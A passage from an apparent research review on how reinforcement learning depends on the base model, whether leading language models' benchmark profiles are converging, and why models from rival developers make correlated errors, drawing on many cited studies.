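The examples came from Countdown itself, which might have made the problem too easy, so Gandhi and colleagues also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of general mathematical text rich in the four habits. After reinforcement learning, Llama again matched Qwen, while a control version trained on similar text without the habits improved little. This is good evidence that the habits caused the gap, though the experiments covered only one game and very small models.

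### Gains from uninformative rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing habits, it might work even when the rewards are meaningless. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that it sometimes does. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialized in mathematics, initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding particular wrong answers by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random by 21.4. The same meaningless rewards usually gave little or no improvement in Llama and OLMo2 models, and sometimes made them worse.

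Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code while solving a problem, although it had no way to run the code. Other models used code badly or not at all:

| Model before reinforcement learning | Answers containing code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change when the answer had to begin with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 points |
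| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 points |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 points |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | −21.6 points |

The same training procedure pushed two models from one developer towards opposite methods, because one was better at using code and the other at using ordinary language. After training with meaningless rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in over 90% of its answers. Across the various rewards, 58% of its improvement came from problems on which it switched from ordinary language to code. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, 94% of the improvement came from problems on which it switched from code to ordinary language.

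Shao and colleagues attribute random rewards' tendency to favour one method over another to a limit in GRPO on how much one update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional, so if it is 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. They argue that this favours whatever the model already tends to write. Without the limit, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance.

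The size of the gains is open to doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that this and other papers compare trained models with starting scores that a better prompt would have raised. Shao and colleagues report in a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that an irrelevant prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points.

The model may also have seen the test questions in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues this, and reports that only correct rewards helped reliably on newly generated problems. Shao and colleagues' results on the 2025 AIME, which was held after the models' training data ended, also support this, since rewards other than those for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Still, whether pretraining had given Qwen a useful method or just the answers, the difference between the model families existed before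 the reinforcement learning.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that a Llama model also improved on two kinds of logic puzzle when trained with uninformative rewards, so such gains are not unique to Qwen models.

### Closing the gap with more data

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) closed a broader gap between Llama and Qwen. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B on the same mathematics problems with the same reinforcement learning. Qwen improved on both easy and hard tests, and its answers became steadily longer. Llama barely improved, and it got worse on one set of grade-school problems. It tended to state an answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens.

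Wang and colleagues then added a stage called mid-training between Llama's pretraining and the reinforcement learning. They trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages, and then on 20 billion that included many worked solutions. In the version with long worked solutions, Llama's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.4% to 25.8% before any reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, it performed about as well as Qwen. The choice of data mattered a lot. Training on one popular collection of mathematical web pages gave only a marginal benefit, and Llama still repeated itself.

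This took about 26,000 times as much text as Gandhi and colleagues used, though mathematics is much broader than one number game. Some of the worked solutions came from stronger models, so part of the improvement is due to distillation.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Wang and colleagues saved copies of Llama after 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mid-training. The two copies scored about the same on ordinary benchmarks, but the one with more mid-training was better after reinforcement learning. Two base models can therefore have similar benchmark scores and still differ in how much they will gain from later training.

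### Ceiling and speed

A gap that remains after some fixed amount of training might mean that one model learns more slowly, or that it can never catch up. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separate these possibilities by fitting a curve to the results of each training run:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of answers that are correct after an amount C of reinforcement-learning computation, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches as C grows. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is.

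In an invented example, B is 2, and C_mid is 1 for one recipe and 2 for another. At C = 1, the faster recipe has made 50% of its possible gain and the slower one 20%. At C = 10, they have made 99% and 96%. If their ceilings are equal, the difference in scores shrinks toward zero with more training, although the slower recipe always needs twice the computation to reach the same score. If the ceilings differ, more training never closes the gap.

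Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on such comparisons, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. Several choices raised the ceiling:

- A different formula for turning rewards into parameter changes helped considerably.
- More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.
- Larger batches of questions and a higher limit on the length of answers raised it too, but slowed early progress.

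Other choices mainly affected speed. These included how to average the error over answers of different lengths, how to rescale the rewards, and how to keep the machines that write answers and the machines that update the model from waiting for each other.

The division is not strict. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe and reversed them one at a time, most versions reached almost the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Even the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in this combination. Each component's contribution depends on the others, as it does in a transformer.

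The curves seem useful for prediction. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the next 50,000. But the curves describe performance on new questions of the same kind as the training questions, and the ceiling for one training recipe isn't a limit on what a model could ever learn.

Khatri and colleagues also tried a different starting model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture of experts. Its ceiling was much higher, and it beat the smaller model's result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. Scout differs in size, architecture and pretraining, so this doesn't show which of these differences raised the ceiling.

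### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Enough reinforcement learning might erase differences between starting models if it can teach them new abilities. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model limits what further training can achieve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A base model that solves each of two problems 10% of the time has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@100 of almost 100%. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% because the model is right more often, but pass@100 falls to 50% because it can no longer solve the second problem.

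Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in Qwen and Llama models, across mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. The researchers also read the base model's solutions to some very hard problems and found at least one with sound reasoning for most of them, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result.

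Yue and colleagues found that six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results. A model distilled from a stronger one, however, did better than its base model at every k they tested, where k is the number of attempts allowed per problem. They concluded that distillation can introduce new reasoning patterns, while the reinforcement learning of the time could not. They suggested that reinforcement learning might be able to do so with longer training, or with training in which a model takes many actions and sees their results.

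Some early evidence suggested that later training can add new solution strategies. ProRL, a project that Khatri and colleagues describe, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and reported strategies that the base model didn't have.

### Newer tests

The results from 2026 are mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the view that training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. It examined 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When given up to 64 attempts, the base model solved all 29.

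Other studies found that training extended what a model could do:

- *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model with 27 billion parameters to write formal specifications for programs. In 256 attempts per problem it solved 96.3% of them, while the version from before reinforcement learning solved 85.7%. The trained model alone solved 33 problems, and the earlier version alone solved one.
- *KARL* (2026) trained GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model, to search for information. Its best result in two attempts was better, on average, than the original model's best in 16.
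- *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. This held for three algorithms and several models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Two of these studies involve agents that take many actions, as Yue and colleagues had suggested. But 16 attempts are too few to refute their claim, since base models often needed far more to catch up. In *AuXSpec*, the gap was already narrowing, from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

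*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reconciles some of the conflicting results. Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B the same training on 48,000 mathematics problems. In mathematics, training most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a planning task that Qwen rarely solved at first, training raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Training seems to extend a model's range most where the model starts out weak.

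The same training moved Qwen and Gemma in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics, which is direct evidence of path dependence. The starting models differed in more than one way, since Gemma had already been through some post-training and Qwen had not.

Cheng and colleagues also compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after training, using 16 answers per question each time. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the earlier answers to the same question. These strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the base model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

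Their theory explains how the starting model's preferences can survive. Suppose a model uses strategy A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and only B and C work on the training problems. In an idealized version of reinforcement learning, A disappears and the model uses B 75% of the time and C 25%, keeping their three-to-one ratio. A second model that started with more of C relative to B would also end with more of C. Either model will fail a later problem that needs A, even if it could have solved that problem before training.

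Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. If a base model finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 256 attempts has only about a 2.5% chance of finding it. Training that makes this solution common effectively gives users a new ability, even though the base model could already produce the solution.

### Does the better starting model stay ahead?

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) give the clearest answer so far in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, which uses chess. Language models learn from so much varied text that it is hard to tell which abilities come from pretraining, whereas researchers can control which games a chess model sees. The team trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then on examples that list possible continuations before giving a move. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning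 on puzzles with known solutions, covering 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning. As reinforcement-learning computation rose from 10^16 to 10^20 operations, the rank correlation between pretraining loss and the fitted final score strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. So the better starting models stayed ahead, and their lead tended to grow on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On easy puzzles, the strongest models had little room left to improve, so their progress looked slower.

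Shen and colleagues also tracked how the probability of each move changed. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made correct moves that the model already favoured more likely. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. This could explain why both sides of the dispute found supporting evidence.

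The main pattern also held outside chess. Among copies of a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, those with more pretraining again finished higher and improved faster.

All the chess models used the same basic transformer design, so Shen and colleagues can't say whether an architecture's advantage would survive in the same way. In the closest comparison, Olmo Hybrid lost its mathematics lead over Olmo 3 during later training on data chosen for Olmo 3. Whether an architecture keeps its lead may therefore depend on how well the later training suits it.

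## Are the benchmark profiles of leading models becoming more alike?

The leading models are getting closer in overall capability, but it is less clear that their capability profiles are converging. Some developers' models have kept the same relative strengths and weaknesses for more than two years, although these differences have recently been shrinking. Nearly all the evidence comes from models as companies release them, so it can show whether profiles differ but can rarely show why they do.

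### How to reduce many scores to a few numbers

Here are the percentage scores of four invented models on three benchmarks. One developer made A and later C, and another made B and later D.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 14 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 34 | 36 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 63 | 47 | 70 | 60 |
| D | 67 | 63 | 80 | 70 |
| Average | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 |

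Most of the variation comes from some models being better at everything. Model A is 20 points below the overall average, and scores in mathematics are 10 points below those on the average benchmark, so A should score 20 in mathematics. It actually scores 14, which gives it a residual of −6. The same calculation for every cell gives the models' profiles with their levels removed:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Science |
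|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | −6 | 0 |
| B | −6 | +6 | 0 |
| C | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| D | −3 | +3 | 0 |

Models A and C, which share a developer, are relatively good at coding, and the other developer's models are relatively good at mathematics, but both differences halved between generations.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such patterns automatically. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. In this table, the first of these sums, or components, gives the three benchmarks similar positive weights and accounts for 95% of the variance. Researchers call a component like this a general capability factor. The second component contrasts coding with mathematics and accounts for the other 5%.

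That 95% doesn't measure whether profiles are converging, because PCA doesn't use the order in which the models came out. The first component would still account for 95% if the residuals had doubled from 3 to 6 instead of halving.

Simple averages also fail when models have taken different tests. Item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams, avoids this by putting ability and difficulty on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it from single questions to whole benchmarks:

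score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The curve is S-shaped, so the same improvement in capability adds many points in the middle of the curve and few near the top. A residual is now the difference between a model's actual score and the score on the curve.

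Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

### One large dimension and a small one

Benchmarks mostly rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks (it also gives the number as 15) and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

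The small gap between those medians raises a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Kearns (2025) explains the usual criteria in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Scores on a mathematics test should agree with scores on other mathematics tests and agree less with scores on tests of other abilities. If a mathematics test predicts coding scores nearly as well as it predicts other mathematics scores, it may mostly measure a model's general ability.

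The common factor in benchmark scores may mostly reflect model size. On 19 reasoning tasks, Kearns found an average rank correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after he removed the effect of parameter count. An ordinary factor analysis of the same data produced one dominant factor, which partly reflected size.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the scores behind the ECI. The first component captured about half the variance, with positive weights on all its main benchmarks. A smaller component was on the borderline of what random data would produce. Models that scored high on it tended to do well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and badly at video, visual physics puzzles and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five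 lowest were all from OpenAI.

Ho and colleagues found a related pattern in their residuals. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the curve predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted. On GeoBench, which tests understanding of images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

A general factor doesn't dominate every set of tests. In *DEPART* (2026), a study of models working in many languages, a typical model's overall score differed from the average model's by about 6 percentage points. But its score on any one benchmark typically differed by about 12 points from what its overall score and the benchmark's difficulty would predict. Averaging over those benchmarks would therefore hide most of the differences between the models.

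### Deep and contingent readings

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do many things.

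PCA can produce a strong general factor whether or not the skills being tested are related. Suppose coding and mathematics have nothing in common, and each improves only when a developer spends money on it. If every developer spends more on both each year, newer models will beat older ones at both, and the general factor will measure spending. Comparing models released at the same time doesn't fully solve this, because their developers have different budgets.

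The component that separates Claude from OpenAI's models is weak evidence for the contingent reading. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would check whether the general factor predicts scores on a benchmark of an unusual ability that no developer had trained for. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which abilities qualify. Benchmarks also attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which biases the choice of tests.

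In a deep world, forecasters can expect improvement on ordinary tests to carry over to work that no benchmark covers, while in a contingent world someone has to train models for that work.

### Four abilities instead of one

A September 2026 version of the index scores each model on four abilities. It also includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, and people and models can't be placed together on a single scale. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, whereas many models do the opposite.

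The developers named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

- Fluid Intelligence covers abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI.
- Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning covers chemistry, biology and other science questions, along with FrontierMath.
- Agentic Capabilities covers long practical tasks, including software work.
- Legacy QA covers older question-answering tests.

The four-ability model predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did, by about 1,000 ± 33 on its developers' cross-validation measure. This is good evidence that a single scale doesn't capture everything, though part of what it leaves out is the difference between people and machines.

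Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the fitting procedure found different sets of abilities. The developers therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and biased the fit towards each new model improving on its predecessor in all four abilities. All ten runs then found the same four abilities, but four of the runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on Agentic Capabilities.

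Legacy QA may not be an ability at all. The tests that define it most purely were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so it may partly reflect when people stopped using those tests. Estimates of Legacy QA for recent models come from the assumption that new models improve. The four-ability model therefore can't show whether the leading models' profiles are becoming more alike.

### Why models can look more alike than they are

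Comparing models released years apart strengthens the general factor. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Epoch AI points out that models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

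Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured this effect in 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, and for 77% after he subtracted the average improvement over time from each benchmark.

Missing scores can have a similar effect. For its PCA, Epoch AI filled each gap using the scores of the five most similar models. This is a reasonable way to complete a table, but it makes a model look typical on the tests where its score is missing. Developers also choose which results to publish, so a model may well have done badly on a test its developer didn't report.

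Scores near the maximum also hide differences, so Epoch AI calculates a separate score for a model in a field only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of that field's benchmarks.

Profiles on public tests can also converge because developers aim at the same tests. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers as players who divide their spending between abilities to win more comparisons. In this model, similar methods of production lead to similar profiles, and lasting differences in which abilities each developer can improve cheaply can keep profiles apart. But in one numerical example, two developers with very different methods end up with almost identical profiles because both are scored on the same tests. The two developers' AI systems could still differ on work that the tests leave out.

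### A weaker general factor doesn't show divergence either

Krakauer argues that models have been diverging. The first component explained 92% of the variance on the five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. He attributes the fall to developers specializing, for example in mixtures of experts or in models that write code.

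The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. Seven models is a very small sample, and no second component passed his test against shuffled data. The average score also rose from 59% to 80%, which left the later models less room to differ in overall score. If models' overall scores move closer together while their profiles stay equally different, the first component's share falls even though no model has become more specialized.

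Krakauer also found that 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks became negative after he removed the first component. He interprets this as a trade-off between abilities. But removing the component almost guarantees that result. The component weights the five benchmarks nearly equally, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark has to come with negative ones on others. Five equally variable quantities that sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

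### Following developers from one generation to the next

Answering the question would require measuring whether each developer's residuals shrink from one generation to the next. In the invented table, they fell from 6 points to 3, so the profiles converged. Every developer's models must take the same tests, and those tests must leave room for the newest models to differ.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) does something close to this for one developer. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains the method, which keeps the difficulty and slope of every benchmark fixed and re-estimates a model's capability from only the benchmarks in one field. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

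Claude still had an advantage in software engineering in May 2026, as it had in most generations. Its weakness in mathematics may have been disappearing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had mathematics scores within one point of their general scores. But some fields had only two benchmarks, so a difference of a point or two could easily be noise.

Raman and colleagues cover many developers over a longer period. They use LM Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes are used to rate each model in categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. Unlike a percentage score, a rating has no maximum. For each date between March 2024 and September 2026, Raman and colleagues calculated residuals in eight categories for every developer's highest-rated model, as in the invented table.

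They found that 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category kept the same sign in all 11 quarters. Anthropic, for example, was always weaker in the English category than its overall rating predicted, and Cohere was always stronger in creative writing. If each sign were an independent coin flip, each combination would have about a one in 1,000 chance of keeping the same sign throughout, so probably none of the 104 would. The quarters aren't independent, because a developer's best model may stay the same for months, but 29 is still far more than would be expected by chance.

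The residuals first grew and then shrank. The same happened among the 14 developers present throughout, so newcomers don't explain it. The recent trend is therefore towards more similar, though not identical, profiles. Raman and colleagues found that the average similarity between pairs of developers' residuals was almost exactly the same as in shuffled data.

Overall ratings converged more clearly. From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between the top-rated model and the tenth fell by 53%, and the gap between the top and the fiftieth fell by 66%. Part of this narrowing could be due to more models being listed, since the fiftieth-best of 400 will usually be closer to the top than the fiftieth-best of 100.

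Another of their results is weaker evidence for convergence in profile than it seems. When a developer was 10 points further behind the leader in a category, its next model tended to improve by an extra 4.8 points. Measurement noise alone would have produced only about one extra point. But the calculation gives each developer its own normal rate of improvement in each category, so it tests whether developers improve faster than usual when they are further behind than usual. That could happen even if each developer kept returning to the same uneven profile.

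LM Arena also measures voters' preferences, which depend partly on style. Voters may find it increasingly hard to tell which of two good answers is better, which would shrink the measured differences in both level and profile even if the models were no more alike on hard problems. The apparent profile also depends on the tests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have similar residuals on LM Arena, with strengths in following instructions and handling long queries, but they are at opposite ends of the second component in Epoch AI's data.

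### How much of the profile comes from architecture?

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes using the scores of more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They divided the variation in scores among the benchmark, the model's architecture, the person or organization that submitted it, and its type of later training. An effect changes a model's profile only if it varies between benchmarks, because a uniform effect changes only the model's overall level.

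| Source of variation | Share from differences in level | Share from differences in profile |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Submitter | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Type of later training | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Most of the rest came from some benchmarks being harder than others, from combinations of these causes, and from variation the study couldn't explain. Architecture affected level somewhat more than profile, and later training affected profile much more than level. The submitter's large share probably reflects data, computation and training methods that the leaderboard didn't record.

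A separate analysis in the same study estimated a general factor and a specific ability for each benchmark. Models set up to follow instructions in a chat scored much higher on the specific ability for IFEval, which tests instruction-following, and lower on the one for MuSR, a test of less formal reasoning. In this dataset, mixtures of experts had a lower general factor than other models with the same number of parameters, as expected given that they use only some of their parameters for each token. Their specific abilities hardly differed from other models', apart from a small and uncertain disadvantage on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

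These models are a narrow sample of possible designs. Many are modified copies of a few base models, so an architecture's share can include the effects of its base models' training data. All six benchmarks also use fairly short inputs, on which even a transformer and a state-space model tend to have similar strengths.

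## Why do models from rival developers resemble one another?

Models from rival developers often give the same wrong answers, and more capable models do so more often. Some of this agreement arises because certain questions are hard or misleading for any system. But the models also make the same arbitrary choices when no answer is right, which suggests that their developers share something.

Models from rival developers may resemble one another because a problem has one good solution, which every capable learner eventually finds. Or they may be similar because their developers use the same web pages, designs, chips and tests, and train on the outputs of one another's models.

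A developer that had lost contact with the rest of the field in 2015, and had used its own texts, chips and tests ever since, would help show why models resemble one another. If the reason is that there is one good solution, its best system would have much the same strengths and weaknesses as an equally capable system elsewhere. If the reason is what developers share, its system would have different weaknesses and might solve problems that every other system misses. No such developer exists, so researchers have to rely on clues from models that are all connected in some way.

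### Correcting agreement for chance

Wrong answers are better clues than right ones, because any two good models will agree on most right answers. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. They will both be right on about 810 questions and both wrong on about 10, so they match on 82% of the questions by chance alone. The usual correction is

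κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

which is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always match. If the two models are both wrong on 50 questions instead of 10, they are both right on 850 and match on 90%. Then κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. For two models with 50% accuracy, the same 90% would give a κ of 0.80, because chance would produce a match only half the time.

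This version counts two different wrong answers as a match. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) count only identical answers. If each question has four options and the models chose the same wrong option on 40 of the 50 questions they both missed, observed agreement is 89%. Independent models would both miss only 10 questions and choose the same wrong option on about a third of them, so expected agreement is 81.3% and κ is 0.41. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that split 51–49 and 49–51 between two options count as nearly the same.

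### Does agreement rise with capability?

Goel and colleagues applied their measure to 130 open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets, and the rise was steeper among models trained to follow instructions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

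| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models again agreed with each other more. In the regression on HELM, the agreement rate is about 13 points higher when both models are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, but only 2 points higher when they share a developer. On Hugging Face, higher accuracy adds about 5 points, less than a shared developer (7) or a shared architecture (8).

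Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, made unusually similar errors on HELM. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models. Models that had found a good solution separately would probably not share almost every mistake, so a common origin seems more likely.

Newer models show a similar pattern when they act as judges, choosing the better of two answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open one was only 0.07. On this test, sharing a developer mattered much less than being at a similar level, though the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

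### How much comes from the questions?

The two models with 90% accuracy in the earlier example could have the same κ of 0.44 even if they had nothing in common except the questions. Suppose 800 of the questions are so easy that neither model misses any, and each model has an independent 50% chance of being wrong on each of the other 200. Both models will then be wrong on about 50 questions, which gives the same κ.

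In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) used item response theory to add question difficulty to the baseline. They also gave each answer option its own difficulty, to allow for wrong answers that tempt everyone. With these changes, most of the excess agreement disappeared on both leaderboards, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

But this correction can remove too much, because it estimates difficulty from the same models. If every model has the same weakness, the questions that expose it look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. When they analyzed only the 40 random forests, which combine many decision trees, the errors looked unrelated. The correlation appeared after they added other kinds of model, for which different cases were hard. The same happened with OpenAI's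 models on HELM. Jo and colleagues conclude that the leaderboard data can't settle which explanation is right.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Question difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since hard questions are hard for people too. However, the human figures come from other studies that used different questions.

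*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) examines why some pairs of models share more errors than others. Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much smaller two models' answers became when compressed together rather than separately, since texts with similar wording and structure compress well together. They corrected for the length of the answers and the characters in them.

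Pairs of models with less shared structure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, even after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning. The effect was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.22. Question difficulty can't easily explain the effect, because every pair answered the same questions. Tieman and Markou also used their measure of shared structure to choose groups of five models, which gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

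### Agreement where no answer is right

If models resemble one another because they have all found a good solution, they should differ more when many answers are equally good. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests, using an embedding model to compare the meanings of their answers. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82, while unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some wording matched exactly. For example, DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description.

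Comparing these scores with those of unrelated answers exaggerates the effect, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Neither study collected human answers.

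*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for single words and counted exact matches rather than using similarity scores. Asked to name a tree, the models said "oak" 95% of the time. Asked to pick any word, they said "serendipity" 46% of the time. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. Word frequency in ordinary text doesn't explain this concentration. If models had drawn from the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the most popular answer would have had an average share of 12% instead of 63%.

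An isolated system might well output "oak", since it is a familiar tree, but it is much harder to see why it would output "serendipity". Chinese models were also about as conformist as leading American ones, so whatever causes these habits affects models from both countries.

### Shared web data

Most leading developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't measure how much of it overlaps. But some evidence suggests that shared habits begin in pretraining. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, gave a Llama base model about 1,000 examples of following instructions. Thirty of these showed the format of a metaphor, but none covered the five topics in the test. The model then favoured a particular comparison for four of the five topics, which it must have learned in pretraining.

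Fortier and colleagues next added a single example that compared time to a sandwich. The model still preferred to call time a river, and it used no food metaphors for time. It did learn the sandwich metaphor when the example appeared five to seven times. Later training can therefore change these preferences, but a few examples mostly strengthen existing ones. This fits Parikh's finding that, in three open training pipelines, the imitation stage moved models towards the common answers more than any other stage.

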